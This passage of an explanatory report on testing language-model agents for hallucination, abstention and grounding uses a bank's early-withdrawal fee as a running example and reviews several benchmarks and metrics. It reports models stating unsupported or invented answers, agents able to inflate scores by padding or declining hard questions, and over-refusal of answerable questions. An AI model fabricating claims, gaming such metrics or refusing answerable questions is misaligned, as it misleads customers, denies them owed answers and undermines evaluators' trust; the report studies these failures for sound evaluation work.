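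Scoring each reply as right, wrong or declined also provides no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess $15, but please check with a branch". Kalai and colleagues kept the three categories for simplicity and would like to see tests that handle such answers. Until those tests exist, a bank has to decide in advance how to score hedged answers.

### AA-Omniscience and its two error rates

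Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, publishes scores on a current test that penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including business, law, health and software. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 by removing questions that had become too easy, and it corrected ambiguous ones, so the new scores are not comparable with older scores.

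Jackson and colleagues give the model no documents or tools. They instruct it to give only the answer, and to make clear if it does not know, because that is better than getting the answer wrong. They do not tell it how much better. Another language model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect.

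Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model got right. The others are

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score sets L at 1, which gives a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it did not give a right one. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong.

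Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads on accuracy with 79% and on net score with 67. The difference of 12 is the percentage of questions it answered wrong. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it did not get right, and this share is its hallucination rate. The published scores are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. The table compares Fable with two invented models.

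| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 12/21 = 57% |
| Knows less, makes as many errors | 40% | 12% | 48% | 28 | 12/60 = 20% |
| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The first two models give a customer a wrong answer equally often, but the one that answers fewer questions correctly has a hallucination rate about a third as high. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's current list, at 8%. Another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the list, at 1%.

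The hallucination rate can still show a change that accuracy does not. On the old question set, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate was 38 percentage points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 39% to about 22% of all questions.

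Combining accuracy and the hallucination rate into one score can slightly lower a model's score when it learns more answers and makes no new errors. Artificial Analysis also compiles an overall index of model ability, which gives a 10% weight to accuracy on this test and a 5% weight to one minus the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines 90. It earns 7.9 index points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate, or 10.04 in total. If it then learns the answers to ten questions that it used to decline, its accuracy rises to 80%. But its 120 errors are now a larger share of the questions it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60% and its total falls to 10.00.

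The net score does not have this quirk, but it fixes the penalty for a wrong answer at one point. Jackson and colleagues were uneasy that a model which declined every question would have come fourth out of 36 at the launch in 2025, and they considered lowering the penalty to half a point. But most of those models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so the high placing seems fair if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. A bank would more likely want to raise the penalty than lower it.

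A higher penalty can change which model is best. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's newest model in the comparison, has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4% at its medium reasoning setting. Its accuracy can't be determined from that rate alone, but it can be bounded. Three settings of Fable hold the top three places with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon's net score is at most 64 and its accuracy at most about 66%. The table shows how large the penalty must be for Carbon to overtake Fable at three assumed levels of accuracy.

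| If Carbon's accuracy is | It is wrong on | Its net score is | It overtakes Fable when L exceeds | Which is a threshold of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.2% | 43 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 55% | 1.8% | 53 | 2.4 | 70% |
| 65% | 1.4% | 64 | 1.3 | 57% |

With the bank's penalty of 9, the choice hardly depends on the assumption. Fable would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 per 100 questions, which is worse than declining everything. Carbon would score higher than Fable at any accuracy above about 5%, and higher than declining everything at any accuracy above about 26%.

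This comparison treats the models' behaviour as fixed, although neither was told that an error might lose nine points. Fable might have withheld many of its weakest answers if it had been told. A fairer comparison would use risk-coverage curves, which are part of measuring confidence, to show how each model's error rate falls as it declines more questions.

The reasoning setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers, may matter too. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) placed Carbon first on AA-Omniscience at its high setting. The same day, Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous flagship. At the medium setting, Carbon now ranks ahead of Argon. The change of setting probably explains the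 difference, so a company should test the setting it will run.

At the 2025 launch, Jackson and colleagues found that the most reliable model also varied by subject, with GPT-5.1 leading on business questions and Claude 4.1 Opus on law. So a bank would learn more from the business results than from the overall ranking.

AA-Omniscience supplies no documents, so it measures factuality and abstention when a model works from memory, but not grounding. A model could rank first on the benchmark and still misread the $40 fee in the bank's policy, or apply it to a deposit from 2024.

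## Recognising that the documents do not answer the question

Once an agent has documents, it must judge whether they contain the answer. Testing this requires questions paired with documents, including questions that the documents do not answer.

### A property of the question and the text together

Whether evidence is sufficient depends on both the question and the text. The bank's current policy is relevant to any question about the fee, but it is sufficient only if the deposit was opened on or after 1 March 2026. A high rank from the retriever therefore doesn't show that the agent has enough evidence to answer.

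Sufficiency is also separate from truth, as the superseded policy showed. A system can apply Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency before writing anything, because the definition requires only the question and the text, whereas a test for grounding requires a statement to check.

Their rules for difficult cases are fairly strict. A reader may combine facts but not invent a link between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. The evidence becomes sufficient if the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it is sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. An ambiguous question can still have sufficient evidence if the text answers each interpretation.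 If the bank approved the memo with the $15 fee, a customer who asked about "my deposit" without giving a date could get both fees and the dates when each applies.

A missing document doesn't always make the evidence insufficient. The labelling rules in *EviBench* (2026), a test of product questions, require an answer whenever the remaining sources contain one. If a bank's policy page fails to load but an approved fee schedule lists a $40 charge and its start date, the agent should answer from the schedule.

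### What models did without sufficient text

Joren and colleagues used a language model to label many question-and-text pairs. They first labelled 115 difficult pairs by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. Searching the text for the correct answer's words gave the right label 81% of the time, but a live system has no correct answer to search for. Questions that require inference may be harder to label. *Knowing What’s Missing*, by Jain and Garimella, reports that simple prompts often fail on these questions and that it helps to have the model first suggest what information is missing.

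Models declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Part of that drop is welcome, because the documents contained the answers to some of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined, especially if the question required several facts.

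Those percentages describe models from 2024 and are now out of date, but the reasons models sometimes answered correctly from insufficient text are still useful to anyone writing a test. Joren and colleagues found eight, including knowledge from training, a lucky reading of an ambiguous question, and mistakes by the rater. A guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, so a bank's test should ask "What is the fee?" about the 2024 deposit rather than "Is there a fee?"

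These correct answers are also why Joren and colleagues did not make the system decline whenever the text was insufficient. Their selective-generation method combines the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right with a smaller model's label of the text as sufficient or insufficient. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns the two into a predicted risk of hallucination, and the system declines when that risk passes a chosen threshold.

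Using the sufficiency label alongside the model's confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised accuracy among answered questions by more than 10% for Gemma 27B on one dataset, at the most cautious settings. On another dataset, where Gemma was right only 18% of the time overall, the label gave no improvement. The method suits a company that values any correct answer, even one the documents don't support. A bank that counts the unsupported "$15" as an error has less reason to keep such answers, and can require sufficient evidence for every answer.

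### Making questions that the documents cannot answer

Testers usually start from a question that the documents answer and then change the question, the documents or both. The table shows the main changes applied to the bank.

| What the tester changes | Bank case | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the question outside the text | Ask about a June 2024 deposit | The policy does not cover it |
| Removes the answering passage | Leave only pages about savings accounts, and ask about a May 2026 deposit | Decline |
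| Removes one necessary fact | The policy refers to a fee schedule, which is missing | A fee applies, but its amount is not available |
| Alters the passage | Change $40 to $55 in the only approved copy | "$55" |
| Adds a superseded version | Supply both policies with their dates | "$40" |
| Adds an unresolved conflict | Supply both policies with no dates | Report the disagreement and decline to choose |
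| Builds in a false premise | "How do I claim my free withdrawal?" (May 2026 deposit) | Withdrawal is not free; it costs $40 |
| Leaves out a detail | "What does it cost to break my deposit?" | Ask when it began |
| Asks for a judgement | "Should I break my deposit to clear my card?" | Give the fee, but not a verdict |

The amount of text that remains affects how hard it is to recognise that the answer is missing. *SURE-RAG* (2026) tests each question with four versions of the evidence. The first contains every necessary fact, the second lacks at least one, the third shares the topic and much of the wording but lacks the needed connection, and the fourth contains only distractors. An agent might correctly decline when given savings-account pages but still misapply the $40 fee to a 2024 deposit.

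Pooling these cases therefore hides information. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that fact-checking tests put different evidence conditions under one "not enough information" label, and that this choice determines what a score can hide. Testers can fix this by recording how they made each case and reporting the results separately.

Each unanswerable case also needs a matching case that the documents do answer, or an agent that always declines would get a perfect score. The bank could ask the same question about a deposit opened on 28 February 2026 and one opened on 1 March. The agent passes if it declines the unanswerable question and quotes $40 for the other.

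### Noticing a defect and naming it

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built the most detailed test of these defects, *RefusalBench*, from 100 questions that leading models could answer from one passage, and another 100 that drew on several documents. They compiled 176 ways to damage a question or its text, covering six kinds of defect at three strengths. A competent model should answer despite light damage but refuse when the damage is medium or heavy. Language models produced the damaged versions, and a case stayed in the set only if every checking model approved it. A human expert approved 93% of the single-passage cases and 88% of the multi-document cases in a sample.

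Muhamed and colleagues tested over 30 models, which had to either answer the question or refuse with a code identifying the defect in the supplied text. A refusal counted as accurate only if the code was right. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy with one passage, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 did best with several documents, at 47.4%.

| Defect | One passage: answered anyway | One passage: right reason | Several documents: answered anyway | Several documents: right reason |
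|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 12% | 88% | 57% | 29% |
| Contradiction | 12% | 83% | 44% | 42% |
| False premise | 4% | 53% | 12% | 53% |
| Ambiguity | 50% | 31% | 32% | 38% |
| Wrong level of detail | 6% | 8% | 53% | 3% |
| Opinion or prediction requested | 10% | 50% | 33% | 26% |

When given one passage, the models nearly always noticed a question at the wrong level of detail, such as one asking for a city's average income when the text gives two salaries. But they labelled 82% of these cases as missing information, their catch-all label. Detecting a defect is a separate skill from identifying it, and the bank needs both because each defect requires a different response. An undated question requires asking for the date, a contradiction requires someone to fix the documents, and a gap in the policy requires a referral to a branch.

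The figures for missing information are most relevant to agents that search large collections. When given a single passage, models easily recognised that the information was missing, but when given several documents, they answered anyway more than half the time. A bank that tests its agent on one short policy at a time would probably overestimate how well the agent abstains in use.

A model can also do well on unanswerable questions by refusing often, even if it is poor at telling them from answerable ones. On single-passage questions, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of those it should have refused, but refused over 60% of those it should have answered. All the answerable questions in the set were lightly damaged, so it would probably refuse fewer undamaged ones.

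### Reasoning training and the willingness to decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions, with less detail about each defect. The researchers assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. The questions fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, events after the model's training, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. The researchers created some of the missing-context questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

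Their main measure is abstention recall:

abstention recall = unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions

A reply that expressed uncertainty or answered only part of the question could count as abstention. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, graded the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Within the Llama family, increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters hardly improved performance on average.

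Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, and found that training models to reason through problems made them worse at abstaining, with abstention falling by 24% on average. When context had been deleted from a problem, the reasoning models often invented it. Their reasoning sometimes included expressions of uncertainty, but their final answers were definite. One of them, s1.1, solved more problems when it was allowed to reason for longer, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

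Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for verifiably correct answers teach models to commit to an answer, as the incentives discussed earlier would predict. But two models are weak evidence for a general rule about reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, and Muhamed and colleagues found that extra reasoning changed Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

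Later models still answer too readily unless told otherwise. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 unanswerable questions from FaithEval, a set built with unsupportive or misleading text, and the model declined 5.1% of them. This supports the older finding that models seldom abstain unprompted, but it does not show how reasoning training affects abstention, because it does not compare a reasoning model with its predecessor. A November 2026 experiment with partly answerable questions found that clearer instructions change this behaviour considerably.

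### Questions that the documents answer in part

Joren and colleagues label a context as either sufficient or insufficient. The policy is insufficient for the customer who asks about a May 2026 and a June 2024 deposit together, so an agent that declined the whole question would score well, even though it could have stated the $40 fee.

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) piloted five scenarios with three-part questions, such as a student asking about degree requirements, test scores and grades. The reference material covered one, two or all three parts, and Mohammadi scored each part separately. Some of the material could also lead an agent to a false conclusion about what was left out. A comparable case at a bank would be a policy that lists a fee only for newer deposits, from which an agent might wrongly conclude that older ones are free.

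Mohammadi's verdicts look like this when applied to the bank:

| Verdict on one part | Bank reply |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | "$40 for your May 2026 deposit." |
| Answer with an added claim | "$40 for your May 2026 deposit, which we take from your interest." |
| Correctly withheld | "The policy does not cover your June 2024 deposit." |
| Unsupported claim | "Your June 2024 deposit has no fee." |
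| Unnecessarily withheld | "Please ask a branch about both deposits." |

An added claim counts even if it is true, and a hedge does not excuse it. Refusals on safety grounds have their own category.

Mohammadi ran 30 cases five times each on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older Llama 3.1 8B. With only a note that the text was their reference material, Haiku made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material, and to say so where it did not cover part of the question, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. Haiku still answered all the covered parts, while Llama withheld answers to 7% of them.

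The remaining errors mostly made the source sound stronger than it was. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The same kind of error would turn the bank's rule into "early withdrawal costs $40", which drops the date and misleads every customer with an older deposit. These changes are hard to grade, so each claim should be checked against its source. Under the stricter instruction, Haiku, grading its own output, found added claims in 2% of the covered parts, while a stronger model found them in 17%.

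The pilot is small, and one person wrote and labelled the cases. The Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark, by Zhang and Wu (2026), is larger and grades the evidence itself. Mohammadi describes it as having five levels, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. A graded label distinguishes a policy from which the reader must make a small inference from one that leaves out the fee. It doesn't show which part of a reply was wrong, so a bank that gets many two-part questions also needs the separate verdicts. Zhang and Wu found that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts.

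### Conflicting and outdated versions

Two documents can disagree without making a question unanswerable. *EviBench* counts a conflict only if the sources give incompatible evidence about the same fact, product and specification, and nothing available resolves it. The bank's two policies no longer count as a conflict once the agent can see their dates. If the documents gave different phone numbers for a branch, that would be no reason to withhold the fee. When a conflict is real and relevant to the question, the agent should cite both documents and not choose between them.

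Some models choose between conflicting documents based on their order. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, in *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), gave six openly available models a correct and a contradictory document on the same health question, then reversed the order. Between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers changed, and accuracy fell for every model. A bank can run the same test by supplying its two undated policies in both orders. An agent that quotes $40 in one order and nothing in the other has not resolved the disagreement, even if it is right half the time.

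A single outdated or altered passage is harder to handle when nothing contradicts it. Checking whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question cannot expose the problem, because the passage does contain an answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured how much this matters and how far instructions help.

### What an instruction to abstain achieves

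Setiawan tested three small models, of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions, supplying five passages with each question. In the supportive condition, all five passages contained the answer. In the missing condition, none did, though all ranked highly in the search. In the misleading condition, a program replaced the answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, such as another singer's name, and the other four contained no answer. This condition used only the 532 questions that allowed a clean replacement.

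Told to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence. They answered 41.6% of those with misleading evidence, and 63% of these answers repeated the planted name. Setiawan compared that instruction with other approaches:

| Approach | Answered, misleading evidence | Answered, supportive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% |
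| Also abstain if the evidence is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Also reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Also compare with an answer given from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |

The last approach is to ask the model the question again without the passages, and to abstain if it confidently gives a different answer from memory. This catches most planted errors but also discards many good answers. It would work poorly for the bank, because the model's answer from memory could be another bank's fee, and the system would then discard the correct fee from the policy.

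Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. That is fair for questions about the world, but an agent restricted to approved sources should repeat the $55 in an altered policy if nothing shows it to be wrong. The failure then lies with whoever approved the document, and telling the agent to check whether its documents are sufficient to answer the question cannot replace version control.

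The effect of an instruction also depends on the model and the questions. Nguyen and colleagues tried the longer abstention prompt from *AbstentionBench* on GPT-5.1. With the prompt, the model declined 38.7% of the unanswerable FaithEval questions, up from 5.1%. But on FEVER, where the task is to verify claims and only some lack evidence, the share it declined rose from 32% to 84%, and its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 40.0%. Mohammadi's sentence did far less damage, perhaps because it tied abstention to the supplied material and allowed the model to answer the parts that material covered. The two experiments used different models and questions, so comparing them cannot confirm that explanation.

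### Counting over-abstention

The simplest measure of over-abstention is the share of answerable questions that the agent declines. It has a flaw, because some of those questions are ones the agent would have answered wrongly. Setiawan therefore counts only questions that the model has shown it can answer:

over-abstention rate = questions declined / questions the model answers correctly with full evidence

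Suppose the policy contains the answers to 200 test questions, and the bank's agent gets 160 right when a tester gives it the correct passage. In ordinary use, when it has to search for the passage itself, it declines 50 of the 200, including 24 of those 160. Its over-abstention rate is 24/160, or 15%, compared with 50/200, or 25%, on the simple measure. The other 26 refusals may have prevented errors, because the agent did not answer those questions correctly even with the passage.

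The 160 should come from a run without the abstention instruction. Setiawan's came from a run with it, so that instruction's over-abstention rate on full evidence is zero by construction. In the raw answers, however, the instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions when the evidence was supportive. Of those answers, 54% had been wrong and 46% right, so the instruction removed about 205 errors and lost about 173 correct answers. That is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.84 points. The bank's penalty is nine points, so the instruction is clearly worthwhile there.

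A log should also record what caused each refusal. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) distinguishes cases where the model abstains from cases where a later rule overrides its answer, since both produce the same verdict. If the bank's software blocks any answer without a citation, retraining the model to abstain less often will not recover those answers.

Refusing more or less often does not guarantee a better system. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced over-refusal with further training, but found that better refusal behaviour did not necessarily improve calibration or overall accuracy.

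### Changing the evidence to see whether the answer follows

An agent can judge that the text is sufficient and still take its answer from memory. *Twin Worlds* detects this by changing the names. Software replaces the name of each person, organisation and place in the question and the text with an invented name of the same type, consistently throughout. The model answers this altered version, and the software restores the real names in the reply. If the model's answer to the unaltered version came from the text, the two answers should match.

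Nguyen and colleagues do this with three sets of names and compute

score = renamed versions with a matching answer / all renamed versions

The system answers if the score is at least 0.60, so at least two of the three answers must match. One question was which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The text said only that he had spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" five times out of five, and a separate check rated the text as just sufficient. With Bale renamed, the model answered "winger" once and replied twice that there was no information. The score was 0.33, so the system declined to answer.

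Nguyen and colleagues chose 200 unanswerable questions on which repeated answering and the sufficiency check had both done badly. *Twin Worlds* declined 71% of them, compared with 9% for repeated answering and 11% for the sufficiency check. This selection favours *Twin Worlds*, so the results on full datasets are more informative. With GPT-5.1, *Twin Worlds* and the sufficiency check each declined about 70% of the unanswerable FaithEval questions. But on MIRAGE, where the questions are answerable, the sufficiency check declined 50% and *Twin Worlds* only 0.5%.

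The method works best where the answer depends on names, and Nguyen and colleagues leave amounts and clauses to future work. The bank's answer depends on a date and an amount, so a tester would have to choose the changes by hand. If the tester moves the policy's start date from 1 March to 1 June 2026, the agent should stop quoting $40 for the May deposit and reply that the policy does not cover it. An agent that passes both this test and the earlier one with a $55 fee is following its document, but it would also pass if that document had been superseded.

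## Checking each claim against the approved source

An agent can correctly judge that its documents answer a question and still write something they do not support. Supported and unsupported claims often appear in the same sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had ChatGPT write short biographies and found an average of 4.4 separate pieces of information per sentence. In 40% of sentences, some pieces were supported and others were not. A single verdict on the whole sentence doesn't show which part is unsupported, so testers split the answer into claims and check each one.

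### From an answer to a score

Suppose the customer with the June 2024 deposit asks what early withdrawal costs. The agent replies: "You can withdraw from a fixed-term deposit early. Our current policy took effect on 1 March 2026 and sets a $40 fee for deposits opened on or after that date. You opened yours in June 2024, before the policy took effect, so you can withdraw for free."

The tester first splits the agent's answer into claims, each a short statement of one fact. A language model can propose the split. Min and colleagues used one for this, then had people revise the result. Each claim also has to make sense on its own, so the tester rewrites "you can withdraw for free" as "early withdrawal from a deposit opened in June 2024 is free".

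Next, the tester looks for the passage relevant to each claim, using only the current versions of the documents. This restriction changes the result here because the bank's index still contains the superseded policy, which made early withdrawal free. A checker that searched the whole index would find support for all five claims.

A claim is supported if it follows from the passage, contradicted if the passage rules it out, and otherwise not addressed. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested grading instructions with these three labels and a fourth for greetings, opinions and other sentences that need no support. The stricter instructions require the grader to quote an excerpt that fully supports the sentence, and to use outside knowledge only if it is trivial. The excerpt lets a person check the label quickly.

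| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The bank allows early withdrawal from fixed-term deposits | Supported |
| The current policy took effect on 1 March 2026 | Supported |
| Early withdrawal costs $40 for deposits opened on or after that date | Supported |
| A deposit opened in June 2024 predates the policy | Supported, by comparing the dates |
| Early withdrawal from a deposit opened in June 2024 is free | Not addressed |

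The usual score is

supported share = supported claims / all claims that need support

which here is 4/5, or 80%. But the unsupported claim is the only one that answers the customer's question. It is also false, because the bank will charge $15.

Min and colleagues label both contradicted and unaddressed claims "not supported". A bank is better off separating them, because a contradicted claim suggests that the agent misread the policy, while an unaddressed one suggests that it filled a gap in the policy.

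### Averaging, weighting and all-or-nothing

The supported share treats every claim as equally important, an assumption that Min and colleagues state openly. A tester can instead give each claim a weight and compute

weighted share = total weight of supported claims / total weight of all claims

An all-or-nothing test fails any answer that contains an unsupported claim. The table shows all three methods applied to different replies to the same customer. The claim that decides the case has a weight of 4, and every other claim has a weight of 1.

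| Reply | Supported share | Weighted share | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply above | 4/5 = 80% | 4/8 = 50% | Fail |
| The same, plus ten supported background claims | 14/15 = 93% | 14/18 = 78% | Fail |
| Correctly tells the customer that the policy does not cover the deposit, but invents a branch's closing time | 4/5 = 80% | 7/8 = 88% | Fail |
| "The policy does not cover deposits opened before March 2026." | 100% | 100% | Pass |
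| "Fees can depend on when you opened your deposit." | 100% | 100% | Pass |

Averaging gives the same 80% to a reply that misleads the customer about the fee and one that gets only the closing time wrong. Weighting the claims gives the two replies different scores, but the agent can recover most of the lost score by padding its answer. Padding doesn't help under all-or-nothing scoring, but both replies get the same score again. In *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, a review of how researchers assess medical summaries, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) likewise note that yes-or-no verdicts penalise small errors more heavily.

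All-or-nothing scoring also penalizes long answers. If 95% of an agent's claims have support and the errors are independent, a five-claim answer passes 77% of the time and a twenty-claim answer only 36%.

A sensible rule for a bank is to fail any reply whose deciding claim lacks support, and to report the share of claims that are supported separately to guide fixes. Someone has to mark the deciding claim before seeing the replies. None of the three methods catches the last reply in the table, which is true but useless.

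### From FActScore and RAGAS to current tools

FActScore checked claims against Wikipedia rather than against passages given to the model. Min and colleagues chose 183 people, had three systems write their biographies, and paid freelancers about $4 per biography to label the claims. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%, although copying the right Wikipedia page should have earned a perfect score.

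Those systems are long out of date, but how the score works still matters to anyone who uses it. The score excludes replies that abstain, so an agent can raise its score by declining hard questions. It also counts irrelevant claims as failures. These made up about 16% of PerplexityAI's claims, and leaving them out would have raised its score to roughly 85%. Min and colleagues also found more errors towards the end of a biography, partly because early errors lead to later ones. The bank's agent also put its conclusion about the 2024 deposit at the end.

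*Ragas* (2023) applied the idea to retrieval-augmented generation. A language model extracts the statements from an answer, and the faithfulness score, usually called RAGAS faithfulness, is the share of those statements that a reader could infer from the retrieved passages. A separate answer relevance score measures how closely the real question matches the questions a model guesses the answer might be replying to. This score penalises incomplete and redundant answers but does not measure whether they are true.

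Later tools keep this structure. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore with the same two steps of extracting and validating claims. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends claim checking to images, audio and video, and splits both the system's answer and a reference answer into claims. *ragR* (2026), a package for the programming language R, reports faithfulness, answer relevance and two scores for the retrieved passages. The passage scores help separate search failures from the model's errors.

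### RAGTruth and human labels

Testers need human labels to find out whether an automatic checker works (see the section on graders). *RAGTruth* (2024) provides them for nearly 18,000 responses that language models wrote from source material when answering questions, summarising news and turning structured data into text. Annotators labelled each response as a whole, marked any hallucinated words and rated how severe the hallucination was. A fairly small model trained on these labels detected hallucinations about as well as a prompted GPT-4, then a leading model.

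Marking the wrong words in an answer shows whether a checker found the actual error or rejected the answer for the wrong reason. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses RAGTruth but scores whole answers, so its results lack this detail. It also uses DelucionQA, a set of questions about car manuals. These manuals are probably more like a bank's terms than news stories are.

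Human labels can guide a checker as well as test it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how Vectara, a company that has published hallucination rates since 2023, gives its newer grader a pool of human-annotated hallucinations to work from.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding ranks models on long answers. Jacovi and colleagues built it from 1,719 examples and keep 859 private so that developers cannot train on them. Each example pairs a document from the web with a request that the document can satisfy and an instruction to answer only from that document. The documents cover finance, law, medicine, retail and technology. They average 2,500 tokens (words or fragments of words) and run up to 32,000. Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that need mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning.

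An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. In the first version, three language models graded each answer, because models tend to give their own answers higher scores. These three scored their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The second version, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in December 2025, keeps the same examples but uses two newer graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and averages their scores.

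A model could score well on this test by saying almost nothing. If asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company "faced challenges" that affected revenue, which the annual report would fully support. The graders therefore judge separately whether an answer addresses the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't, even when the source supports every claim. In the first version, an answer failed this check only if all three graders rejected it, but the check still lowered scores by 1% to 5% and reversed the order of the top two models. It should also catch the bank reply that fees "can depend on when you opened your deposit".

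| Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, first version | Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 83.6% |
| December 2025, second version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| 25 March 2026, second version | GPT-5.2 | 76.2% |

The March score comes from Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that tracks leaderboards. The graders and their instructions changed between versions, so the drop in scores is not evidence that models got worse. Within the second version, though, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, about five points below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a newer model is not always better grounded.

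An agent that scores 76% may still be right about nearly every claim. If each answer contained twenty claims and the errors were independent, that score would mean about 98.6% of claims had support. The test also gives no credit for declining, since every request can be fulfilled from its document. A high score therefore does not show that a model would tell the 2024 customer about the gap in the policy.

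### Lost conditions, scattered evidence and sums

Splitting an answer into claims can remove the detail that makes it wrong. In one of FActScore's examples, PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023. Wikipedia gives November 2020. If the splitter produces "Teixeira became an American citizen" and drops the date, the check will miss the error. The bank's $40 claim could lose its opening date in the same way. A splitter should keep dates, conditions and exceptions attached to the facts they limit, even if this makes the claims longer.

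Words such as "may" and "most" need the same care. One of the models Mohammadi tested changed "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" into a requirement for explicit consent. A checker that only matches topics would find consent in both and approve the claim.

The support for a claim can also be in a different document from the one the checker is reading. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 PerplexityAI claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported and found three of the labels were wrong. In one case, a man's Wikipedia page did not mention that he had worked at a Romanian newspaper, but the newspaper's page did. Similarly, if the bank's policy refers to "the standard fee" and a separate schedule sets that fee at $40, the checker needs both documents at once to confirm the answer.

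A checker that reads only the text may accept a claim that a table contradicts. Another of the 30 claims said that a film had brought its producer "various" awards. The text of a Wikipedia article agreed, but a table in Wikipedia listed only one. A checker may also reject correct arithmetic because the result appears nowhere in the source. For example, if the $40 fee applies to each deposit, closing two deposits costs $80, but the policy does not contain that figure. A program can redo the sum from the quoted inputs more reliably than a language model can search for the total.

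Mohammadi ran into this problem with the RAGAS faithfulness metric. It gave less than full marks to all 20 replies in a hand-labelled sample, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. It counted arithmetic on supplied figures as unsupported, along with advice and statements such as "I don't have that information". An agent that correctly tells the 2024 customer about the gap in the policy could therefore lose marks. Testers should label statements about missing information separately and check them against the whole approved collection, since no single passage can show that a fee appears nowhere in it.

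### Omissions that mislead

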